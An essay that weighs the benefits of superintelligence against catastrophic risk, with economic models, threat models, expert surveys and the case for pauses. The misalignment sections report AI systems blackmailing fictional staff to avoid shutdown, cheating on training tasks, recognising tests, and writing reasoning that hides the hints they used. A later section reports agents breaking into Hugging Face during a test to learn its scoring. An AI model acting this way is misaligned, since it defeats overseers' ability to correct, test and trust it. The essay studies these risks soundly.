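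Bostrom says that he has left such downsides out. He thinks nobody should be confident that his hypothesis is false, though he says he isn't arguing that it's true. A superintelligence makes the question more urgent, because it would invent technologies much faster than people do and might itself be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

### A system with the wrong aims

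The usual argument that AI will turn against people starts with how companies train it. They teach a system to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug. Money, computers and influence help with nearly all of these goals, so the system may learn to gain power whatever its task, and eventually take power from us.

Amodei thinks this is a vague argument that people mistake for a proof. It assumes that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas researchers at his company have found that AI systems pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. But he accepts a more modest version, which is that AI systems develop strange behaviour for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be both persistent and destructive, and that it will matter more as the systems become more capable.

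He gives examples from laboratory experiments. When researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who could shut it down, and systems from other companies often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways too, as if it had come to see itself as bad. The researchers fixed this by telling it to cheat whenever it could, because cheating would help them find faults in the tasks.

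Critics say that such experiments push the system into misbehaving. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real training tasks. Testing each system before release may not catch the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified some of its tests as tests, and another model behaved worse after researchers altered its inner workings so that it treated a test as real.

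None of this shows that a more capable system would try to take over. The odd cure for cheating worked, which is also a good reason not to despair. Researchers can fix a fault that shows up in the laboratory, and they have far more access to an AI's workings than parents have to a child's.

### Who controls the people who control the AI?

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) retells a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt solves America's problems and ends up running the country. Most viewers would take the yogurt to stand for AI, but Carvalho thinks it could also stand for the small group of people who will control AI.

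Dictators have always needed help from people who can refuse, but an army of drones would obey unless somebody had built it not to. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

Carvalho makes a similar argument about money. The rich have always depended on workers, and he thinks governments built welfare states partly to prevent revolutions. If machines did the work and the fighting, the rich would have less reason to pay for public education or a basic income. A few AI companies could also punish a country that relied on them by cutting off its access, much as a union punishes an employer by striking.

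MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a small lead could become a large one if progress keeps speeding up. Suppose a company's AI doubles in ability after 12 months, again after another 6, again after 3, and so on, while a rival follows the same path six months behind. When the rival starts, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. The leader is twice as capable 18 months after its own start, and nearly five times as capable after 22.5 months.

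That calculation assumes the acceleration continues. When it stops, followers can catch up, and several companies in the United States and China have already built systems of broadly similar ability. Carvalho says the economic part of his argument depends on how easily followers can catch up. Companies could also train AI to refuse orders that help somebody seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to decide now what an AI should do if a president's order seems to conflict with the constitution. Such training would hinder an outsider attempting a coup much more than it would hinder someone who controlled the training and could change the AI's response.

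### Institutions that stop needing people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the world without anyone taking it from them. Competition between companies, governments and cultures has mostly been good for people so far, partly because they all need human participation. Once AI can do nearly everything better than people, an organisation that keeps humans in charge will tend to lose to one that doesn't. As MacAskill and Moorhouse explain, people might voluntarily hand over influence a little at a time until they had hardly any left.

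A hospital might first let an AI read its scans, then plan its treatments, then set its budget. Patients do better after each change, so nobody objects. Twenty years later, nobody on the staff understands the hospital well enough to overrule the AI, and the same is true at the ministry that is supposed to supervise the hospital. Carvalho thinks people may also put less effort into learning difficult skills if they can't compete with machines and see fewer successful people to imitate.

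Oil-rich countries give a rough idea of how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' work. In rich countries, about half of all tax revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, so governments have a reason to keep people healthy and employed. A government that can fund itself from oil has less reason to do so, and many such governments are dictatorships.

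But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Pensioners do no paid work, yet most democracies treat them well because they vote. If people set up good institutions before machines take over the work, those institutions may last.

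These comparisons are imperfect because Norway still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals and oil rigs, and to defend it. No government has ever been able to do without its people. Still, this danger probably leaves more time to reconsider than the others in this section. People could stop at many points, but at each one the next step may look too small to fight over.

### A century of inventions in ten years

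Weapons are more dangerous when they arrive before anyone has worked out how to control them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow it down.

They start with the amount of thinking that goes into research. The human part grows by about 4 per cent a year. The AI part can grow 25-fold, because each year AI companies need about a tenth as much computing power to run a system of given ability and have about 2.5 times as much computing power available. This makes little difference to the total while AI does only a small share of research, but once AI does as much as people, the total will grow almost as fast as the AI part.

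More research doesn't bring proportionally more progress, because people make the easy discoveries first and researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. Using a standard economic model that allows for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade. Growing at 4 per cent a year, human research effort would take more than 160 years to increase that much. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold in ten years. (They say ten billion elsewhere, but their table shows ten million.) To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. The cautious scenario still exceeds that by a factor of about a thousand.

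That allowance is the weakest part of the estimate because it is assumed, not measured. If experiments limit progress in the way Kording and Marinescu describe, extra thinking can't replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average across all fields is what matters, so enough progress in mathematics and computing could make up for none in medicine. But people waiting for a cure would still not have one, and the century could be especially dangerous if tools for breaking into computers improved much faster than vaccines.

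People and governments would not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a much riskier course. The effect would be the same if the century had run at its real speed but everybody had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

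Amodei worries most about biological weapons. Very few people can make one now, and they tend to have a doctorate, a good career and a lot to lose. An AI that coached anybody through the work would give the same ability to people with nothing to lose. Amodei thinks the best objection, though he rarely hears it, is that such people may not be interested, because making a biological weapon might take months of patient work and could infect its maker. He thinks an immediate attack is unlikely once the ability becomes widespread, but that it would be reckless to rely on this for years with millions of people able to try.

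Institutions are already slow to deal with this risk. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 flu virus. When he wrote in January 2026, American federal law still did not require these companies to check what they were selling.

### What can't wait for a superintelligence

Many people who expect superintelligence think that only alignment matters, because a misaligned machine would make the other problems irrelevant and an aligned one could solve them for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, it makes little sense to spend years searching by hand for drugs that an AI will soon be able to find in a week.

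But they list many challenges besides alignment, and some will arrive before a superintelligence can help. For example, someone might use a much less capable AI to seize a government, and would then own the superintelligence once it was built. It would work for the new government, so nobody could use it to restore the old one.

Other problems may come later but need an answer sooner. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, so the first country to build industry in space might outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements about space by around 2027, and point out that the last important one has lasted nearly sixty years. They also think governments should start working out what rights conscious AIs would have. Giving every AI a vote would be unfair, because an AI could copy itself a million times just before an election.

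Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each promise that whichever builds superintelligence first will give the other a fifth of the benefits. Both have a reason to sign now, as most people would rather have £2 million for certain than a one-in-five chance of £10 million. Once one has won, it has no reason to share. But a government that cares above all about beating its rival might prefer to gamble. Each would also need some way to hold the winner to its promise. AI might help with enforcement, but both governments would have to trust the AI first.

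People also take time to learn and to change jobs. A president who takes office a year before superintelligence arrives will probably still be in office when it arrives, however unsuitable. Officials who aren't allowed to use the best AI for confidential work, or don't trust it, won't benefit from its advice in a crisis. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last century was chaotic and often tragic but left people richer and freer. They expect AI's effect on people's reasoning to be good on the whole, and they don't conclude that these problems will end in disaster.

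### Can the same AI build the defence?

In the online magazine Persuasion, a computer industry veteran responds to a call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence by suggesting a test: replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the usual warnings and see which sounds more plausible. An AI that could design a deadly virus could also design the vaccine, perhaps even one that works against all such viruses. It might also help prevent asteroid strikes and famines, so a ban could deprive people of the tools they most need.

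The same knowledge often serves both purposes, but the slow part of producing a vaccine comes after the design. Moderna finished designing its COVID vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. The company still had to test it, make it and get permission to sell it, and Americans couldn't have it until December, by which time the disease had killed more than 1.6 million people worldwide. A superintelligence could have saved at most a few days of design. It might have shortened the later stages too, but people would still have had to manufacture billions of doses and persuade each other to take them.

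Computer security is more encouraging. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about, and produced repairs for 11. More recently, OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel found nearly a thousand flaws.

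Defenders have advantages in computing. A company can check a program before releasing it, and a single repair protects everyone who installs it, but not everyone does. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired the flaw that the WannaCry attack later used. The attack still hit more than 200,000 computers that May, including many in British hospitals, because their owners hadn't installed the update. Faster discovery of flaws makes this problem worse at first, since each published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Amodei thinks defence has some hope of keeping up with attack in computing but much less in biology, where infections spread by themselves but treatments have to be distributed.

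### Will progress in AI make it controllable?

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) argues that people can reasonably expect to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence, even though nobody yet knows how. He compares it to building a battery that lasts longer than today's. Engineers can't build one yet, but they know roughly where the solution will come from, because batteries keep getting better. He contrasts this with using a time machine to bring back a live tyrannosaur, which no current work leads towards.

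Agar thinks Bostrom conflates two claims. The first is that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that wanted to exterminate humanity. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce such a superintelligence. Bostrom's stories about machines that outwit their guards support only the first claim. Similarly, parents can agree that a nuclear-armed psychopath would be very dangerous without expecting their baby to become one.

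He expects AI systems to improve slowly at acting in the world. When he wrote, computers could win quiz shows but couldn't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. If early systems had bad aims, they would pursue them clumsily, people would notice, and programmers would rewrite the faulty code. As the systems improved, they would also monitor one another, much as people do.

In the ten years since, AI has indeed improved step by step, and companies have had many chances to correct it. But they can't correct today's systems by rewriting the offending lines of code, because the systems' behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. Companies mostly change that behaviour by training the systems again.

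An incident in July 2026 is a good test of Agar's other predictions. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had asked them to. In August METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. People did notice, as Agar expected, and OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. But OpenAI didn't establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The agents also did little to restrain one another, since more than half of them took part. Amodei had warned in January that AI systems share so much of their training that they may all fail in the same way.

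Agar's argument would be much stronger if AI could do the research needed to align its successors, but it is hard to know whether its answers are right. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but nobody has a program that checks whether a superintelligence has good intentions. People who check the answers themselves can be misled. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, training a model to win human approval made its answers no more accurate, but people accepted wrong ones more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

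Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI got a more hopeful result in 2023. They wanted to know whether people could train a system more capable than themselves, so they used a model about as good as GPT-2 to supervise the much more capable GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor but not as well as it could. This leaves some hope that weak supervisors can guide strong systems, though the experiment didn't involve a system that was trying to deceive anyone.

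The Persuasion writer says AI has become easier to understand because anyone can now click on a label and read what a chatbot is thinking. That helps, but the written reasoning is often incomplete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models hints about the right answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

Agar could still be right, since companies have fixed many faults and will fix more. But a superintelligence, unlike a battery, might behave better when engineers are watching, and they might not be able to try again if the project fails.

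### When defence has to come first

Defenders can wait until after an attack to respond if it does limited damage, somebody notices it quickly, and the remedy spreads as fast as the harm. Most computer crime meets these conditions, as did the Hugging Face attack, but an attack on a power grid in winter might not.

An epidemic can spread faster than the response to it. If cases double every four days and a vaccine takes 60 days to reach people, cases will have multiplied about 33,000 times by then. Cutting the delay to 30 days reduces that to about 180 times, so a faster response helps a lot. But some protection needs to be in place on the first day, such as stocks of good masks, or lamps that kill germs in the air of a crowded room. These also work against a virus that nobody has identified.

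Defence can also be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with a perfect shield against missiles could attack others without fear of retaliation. If its rivals knew it was building the shield, they might strike before it was ready. To prevent that, countries would need to agree on a treaty before the technology was developed.

Nobody can undo a successful seizure of power, because whoever has seized power also controls the means of undoing it. The same is true of a misaligned system that people can no longer switch off. Safeguards against these dangers have to be in place before the superintelligence is built, and they have to work the first time. People have more time to respond to a gradual loss of influence, provided they keep both the legal right to take decisions back and enough skill to make them.

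Bostrom therefore recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Even if people eventually invent everything they can, the order matters, because a vaccine is much more useful before an epidemic than after it. This order is hard to arrange because companies can sell a more capable AI as soon as it is finished, while hardly anyone wants to buy masks until an epidemic has started.

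## How can the gains be weighed against the new dangers?

Even if people choose carefully which technologies to develop first, building a superintelligence would probably still carry some risk of catastrophe, and somebody would have to decide how much risk to accept. Economists usually assign a value to life at each level of income, count death as zero, and calculate what chance of death would cancel the expected gain. This method ignores much that people care about, such as who ends up in charge, but it helps explain why reasonable people accept very different risks.

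### One gamble with everyone's life

Suppose, for illustration, that life today is worth 6 units to a typical person, and that a superintelligence would either multiply everyone's income by ten or kill everyone.

Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of income improves life by the same amount. If life is worth 6 at today's income, it is worth 6 + ln c at c times that income, or about 8.3 at ten times. A gamble that leads to either extinction, with probability p and a value of zero, or ten times today's income is therefore worth 8.3 × (1 − p). This is better than 6 as long as p is below 2.3/8.3, or about 28 per cent.

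But each doubling of income might improve life only half as much as the one before. In that case life is worth 7 − 1/c, and ten times today's income raises it from 6 to 6.9. The largest acceptable risk is then 0.9/6.9, or about 13 per cent.

| Income multiplied by | Largest acceptable risk if life is worth 6 + ln c | Largest acceptable risk if life is worth 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
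| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 14% |
| Infinity | Anything below 100% | 14% |

The formulas give similar answers for a modest gain but very different ones for a huge gain. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough money can justify almost any risk. With 7 − 1/c, utility never exceeds 7, so someone who already has 6 can gain less than 1 more and would be foolish to risk much of the 6 for it.

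Poorer people have more to gain. By the same formula, someone with a quarter of the typical income has a life worth 3. Ten times that income would raise the value to 6.6, so that person should accept a risk of up to 55 per cent. No single level of risk would therefore suit everyone, even if they all agreed about the odds.

### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, developed this kind of calculation into a model of AI and growth, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published a version in 2024. In the simpler form of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction, δ. The world should keep using it as long as

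δ × v ≤ 10%

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1 per cent, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of a year's consumption and brings 10 per cent, so it is worth having. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. They should stop when it reaches 10.

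How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. It is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for the formula 7 − 1/c. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but brings a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If δ, the yearly risk of extinction, is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start for either value of γ, because the cost is already 12 per cent. Jones says he made up both values of δ to show how much the results depend on them.

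In the fuller model, people face the risk once, when they adopt the AI, and their consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. If γ is 2 and AI raises growth to 10 per cent, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent. If AI made consumption infinite immediately, the largest acceptable risk would still be only 7.1 per cent. This is about half the 14 per cent in the table because ordinary growth would eventually bring people many of the same gains.

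Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction much more than extra money does. Suppose AI also halves the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The largest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 per cent to 29 per cent. Extra money is worth less to people the more they already have, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, because they are what extinction would take away.

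Most of the 29 per cent comes from longer life alone. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year on top of a 1 per cent death rate, so the total weight on future years is 1/0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 75 per cent chance of 67 is worth the same as a certain 50, so people would accept a 25 per cent risk for the longer lives even if they became no richer.

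That calculation assumes that people can get the longer lives only by taking the gamble. If ordinary medicine would have halved the death rate in 30 years anyway, only the earlier arrival of that improvement should count as a benefit of the AI. Jones also leaves out the possibility of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* added pauses to the model, but its code was later found to contain an error. With the error corrected, pausing is the better choice in some cases where it originally was not.

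*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents another model, in which people would spend heavily on reducing the risk of extinction and in some cases would rather not develop the AI at all. When the paper assumes that the risk builds up as the economy grows, people tolerate very little of it if γ is above 1, however fast AI makes them richer.

So it would help to know γ. Economists usually estimate it at between 1 and 2, but across that range Jones's answer falls from about 35 per cent to 4.9 per cent, before he allows for longer lives. The estimates also come from ordinary decisions, such as how much to save, and nobody has ever had to decide whether to risk human extinction for a tenfold rise in income.

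### Does faster growth shorten the danger?

Jones compares a risky world with AI to a safe one without it. But nuclear weapons already exist, and stopping progress wouldn't get rid of them. Even a small yearly risk, if it never fell, would make a catastrophe almost certain eventually.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that humanity can have a long future only if the yearly risk of existential catastrophe eventually falls towards zero. If better technology makes it fall, people should want that technology sooner. Suppose the world faces a risk of 0.2 per cent a year until somebody invents a reliable defence. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 10 per cent. If all technology advances twice as fast, it takes 25 years and the total risk is about 5 per cent.

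The same is true if the risk gets worse before it gets better. The chance of survival is e^(−X), where X is the area under a graph of yearly risk. If people moved faster through the same series of technologies, they would reach the most dangerous period sooner but spend less time in it. The graph would be narrower but no taller, so X would be smaller and survival would be more likely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer people to buy more safety, because they can give up consumption without missing it much. Yearly risk may therefore rise and then fall as countries get richer, as some kinds of pollution have. In an illustrative simulation that starts in 1949, the risk reaches 0.1 per cent a year today and starts falling around 2049. The simulated chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead would raise it by only about 0.7 percentage points.

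This argument doesn't fit superintelligence well, because much of the danger may come from building it rather than from living in a world that has it. If each new system carries a fixed risk, building them faster doesn't change the total risk, just as playing Russian roulette quickly doesn't make it safer. If hurrying also means less testing, the total risk rises. In the model, the total risk of getting through a given range of technologies is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1, so doubling the speed doubles the risk if ζ is 2 and leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, but I suspect it is above 1 when companies are racing.

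The argument also assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which only the dangerous ones speed up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. They also assume good policy. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries, however rich, may spend on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered.

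Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and they don't oppose regulating risky technologies. In the December 2025 version, they say that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is a strong argument against stopping permanently, but a weak one against briefly delaying AI. At 0.1 per cent a year, other risks would add up to about half a percentage point over a five-year delay. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from superintelligence by more than that.

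*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison. It assumes that a one-year delay would cut the risk from AI by about 1 per cent, and estimates that the delay would add only 0.0001 per cent of risk from natural disasters such as asteroids. The first figure is a guess, but it would have to be thousands of times too high for natural disasters to be a good reason to hurry.

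### Whose interests count?

In 2003 Bostrom's main reason for building superintelligence soon was that it would reduce other existential risks. He thought people would probably build it eventually, and so would have to face its dangers at some point. If they built it before advanced nanotechnology, it could help them survive the dangers of nanotechnology, which they would otherwise have to face without its help.

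Bostrom (2026) makes a different argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400, because so few 20-year-olds die each year. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

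(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and Bostrom allows for this by counting each extra year for less as life gets longer. Using a figure from health economics, he values 1,400 years at about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times. This lowers the limit only from 97 per cent to about 93 per cent.

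The comparison so far is between launching now and never launching, but Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. He finds that the best delay is usually a few years. For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while one person in 40 dies each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 19 per cent, which takes about nine years. After that, more people would die during another year of waiting than the extra research would save.

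But a death rate of one in 40 a year is too high. It would mean about 205 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. The average person can have 40 years left without one person in 40 dying each year, because most deaths come in old age. With realistic death rates, the delay in my example would be roughly 15 years instead of nine. Bostrom's timing models therefore overestimate the harm of a short delay.

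The average also leaves out a conflict between old and young. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 1 per cent chance of dying in the next ten years, so she loses very little by waiting for a safer system, but her great-grandmother might not live to see it. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable.

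The strongest argument for much more caution is that extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. Suppose a ten-year delay cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Counting only people alive today, the delay does far more harm than good, because about 620 million people would die during those ten years, while one per cent of the world's population is about 82 million. But if humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year, one per cent of the people still to come is a trillion.

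Future people would also lose very little from the delay. Even if we took a century to make superintelligence safe, a million-year future would have 9,999 centuries left to enjoy it. Bostrom made this argument himself in another 2003 paper, where he calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Jones finds that caring more about the future doesn't always make people more cautious. When he gives the future more weight, the largest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent if AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too. This result again depends on people having to choose now or never. If they could wait a century and get the same longer lives more safely, nearly all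 of those generations would benefit from waiting.

Other philosophers doubt that the future is so valuable. David Thorstad, for example, challenges the argument in a paper that Harris describes in *Summary* (2023). If every century brings a 20 per cent risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would add just one. The trillion future people therefore matter so much only if the world later becomes very safe, though an aligned superintelligence might make it so.

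A deeper disagreement is about whether someone who never exists has lost anything. Many people think not, and governments rarely give much weight to people who might live in a million years. But people alive today care about what happens after their deaths. A grandfather who would risk his own life for a cure might not risk his granddaughter's, and he might not want humanity to end with him.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations and other important factors, so Bostrom says it doesn't tell anyone what to do all things considered. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expects people to use it as an argument for speed anyway, and thinks it has almost no relevance to policy because it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.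 He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, which is a reason to oppose Bostrom's conclusion even without considering future generations.

### What do experts think the odds are?

To use any of these thresholds, we need to know how likely a catastrophe is. The usual approach is to ask AI researchers. In a 2022 survey, 738 of them assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the median researcher gave "extremely bad" a 5 per cent probability.

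In the next year's survey, of 2,778 researchers, about 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. Among those who expected more harm than good, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

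The wording can also produce inconsistent answers. Grace (2022) reports a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of AI causing extinction, but 10 per cent for the chance of extinction because humans failed to control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered the two questions, and many of them were choosing between 5 and 10, so a few answers could have moved the median.

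Those who replied may not be typical, either. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, about 20,000 researchers were invited to take the 2023 survey, so only about 14 per cent took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions assumed the point of view of people who expect doom. If others declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate researchers' worry. But researchers who find the subject silly and those who find it upsetting may both have ignored the invitation, so it is hard to know which way the results are biased.

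People with a good record of forecasting are less worried about extinction than specialists are. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses figures from a tournament in which both groups discussed their predictions. The forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1 per cent, and the specialists put it at 6 per cent. Their record is a reason to trust the forecasters more, but they earned it on elections and wars, which happen often enough to check. We can test a weather forecaster's 10 per cent chances of rain by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of those days, but we can't test predictions of extinction this way.

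Even if every researcher put the risk at 5 per cent, that wouldn't settle whether to accept it. The figure is about equal to Jones's limit of 4.9 per cent, but far below his limit of 29 per cent when AI also lengthens lives. The risk also depends on what companies and governments do next, which is one reason to look for ways to reduce it before deciding whether to accept it.

### Making the gamble safer

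Even a mediocre test can turn a bad gamble into an acceptable one. In the illustration where life is worth 7 − 1/c, people should accept a risk of up to 13 per cent, so they should refuse a new system that has a 20 per cent chance of being fatal. Suppose a test catches half of the fatal systems and passes all the safe ones. Out of 100 such systems, 80 would be safe and pass, 10 would be fatal and pass, and 10 would be fatal and fail. Among those that pass, the risk is 10 in 90, or 11 per cent, which is just below the 13 per cent limit.

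Bostrom found similar benefits when he added tests to his model, because people could launch early if a system kept passing and wait if it kept failing. He warns that this helps only if decision-makers respond to the results. A company that has spent $100 billion on a system may find reasons to think the test was wrong. Some models can already recognise tests, so a dangerous system might pass because it detects that it is being tested.

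Developing protective technologies first is attractive because it needn't delay cures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce the danger of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing all research.

However, people may respond to better safety by taking more risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because people who selfishly want longer lives should be willing to accept more risk than is good for humanity. If better techniques cut the danger from 60 per cent to 30, somebody who had been afraid to launch a superintelligence might go ahead. The techniques would make the world safer if everyone had already intended to launch, but not if everyone had intended to wait.

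Another way to limit the damage is to keep decisions reversible. As Jones notes, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if some of its harm can't be undone. Waiting postpones the benefits but may preserve the chance to change course. A court could try an AI that drafts its judgments and stop using it after a year, provided the judges still knew how to write their own. But a country that had handed control of its army to an AI might be unable to take it back.

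Reversibility also depends on power staying divided. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the supply chain for AI chips across democratic countries, and making sure many companies and governments keep access to the best AI. This would make it harder for any one of them to make an irreversible decision for everybody. But it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities, so some of the protective technologies would need to come first.

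### Slowing down

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have called for an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI because they think that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right about the odds, the risk is above even Bostrom's 97 per cent limit, which supports a ban. If the risk is 5 per cent, a permanent ban would deprive people alive today of a great deal, and they would have to care very much about future generations to want one.

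Most proposals are for a delay. If we count only people alive today, a year's delay would lose at most the 62 million lives that superintelligence might have saved, or about 0.76 per cent of the world's population. So the delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. That is a small reduction to expect from a year of good research if the risk is 20 per cent, but an impossible one if the risk is already only half a per cent.

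Bostrom would put most of the delay at the end, when a system is ready to launch. He thinks researchers will learn much more about safety once they can study that system directly, with its help. The first weeks or months of this should be especially productive, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, usually for a few months or years. In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up development before the pause.

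Amodei wants AI companies to start slowing down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he calls for outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and then cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This was the easiest of the three to promise because it doesn't require either company to slow down unless the other does.

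Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that his company had delayed a model over its own safety concerns. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Their objection is stronger if a slowdown would let less careful companies or a rival country catch up, but weaker if the leading companies are themselves too rushed to be careful, as the Hugging Face attack suggests.

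Bostrom's plan has a practical weakness that Amodei's partly avoids. A pause at the end requires a company to stop just when it has the most to gain from continuing, possibly with a rival only weeks behind. An agreement and a way to check compliance would have to be in place before anyone had a system ready to launch. Slowing down earlier would give people time to arrange this. But Bostrom is right that researchers may learn less from a year with today's systems than from a year with the superintelligent system itself, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

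Any lasting slowdown would probably need the United States and China to agree. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about this than most. He expects governments to take the danger more seriously once they can see what existing systems do. His hope depends on gradual progress. If AI suddenly began improving itself much faster, rivals would have a strong reason to race just when they most needed to agree.
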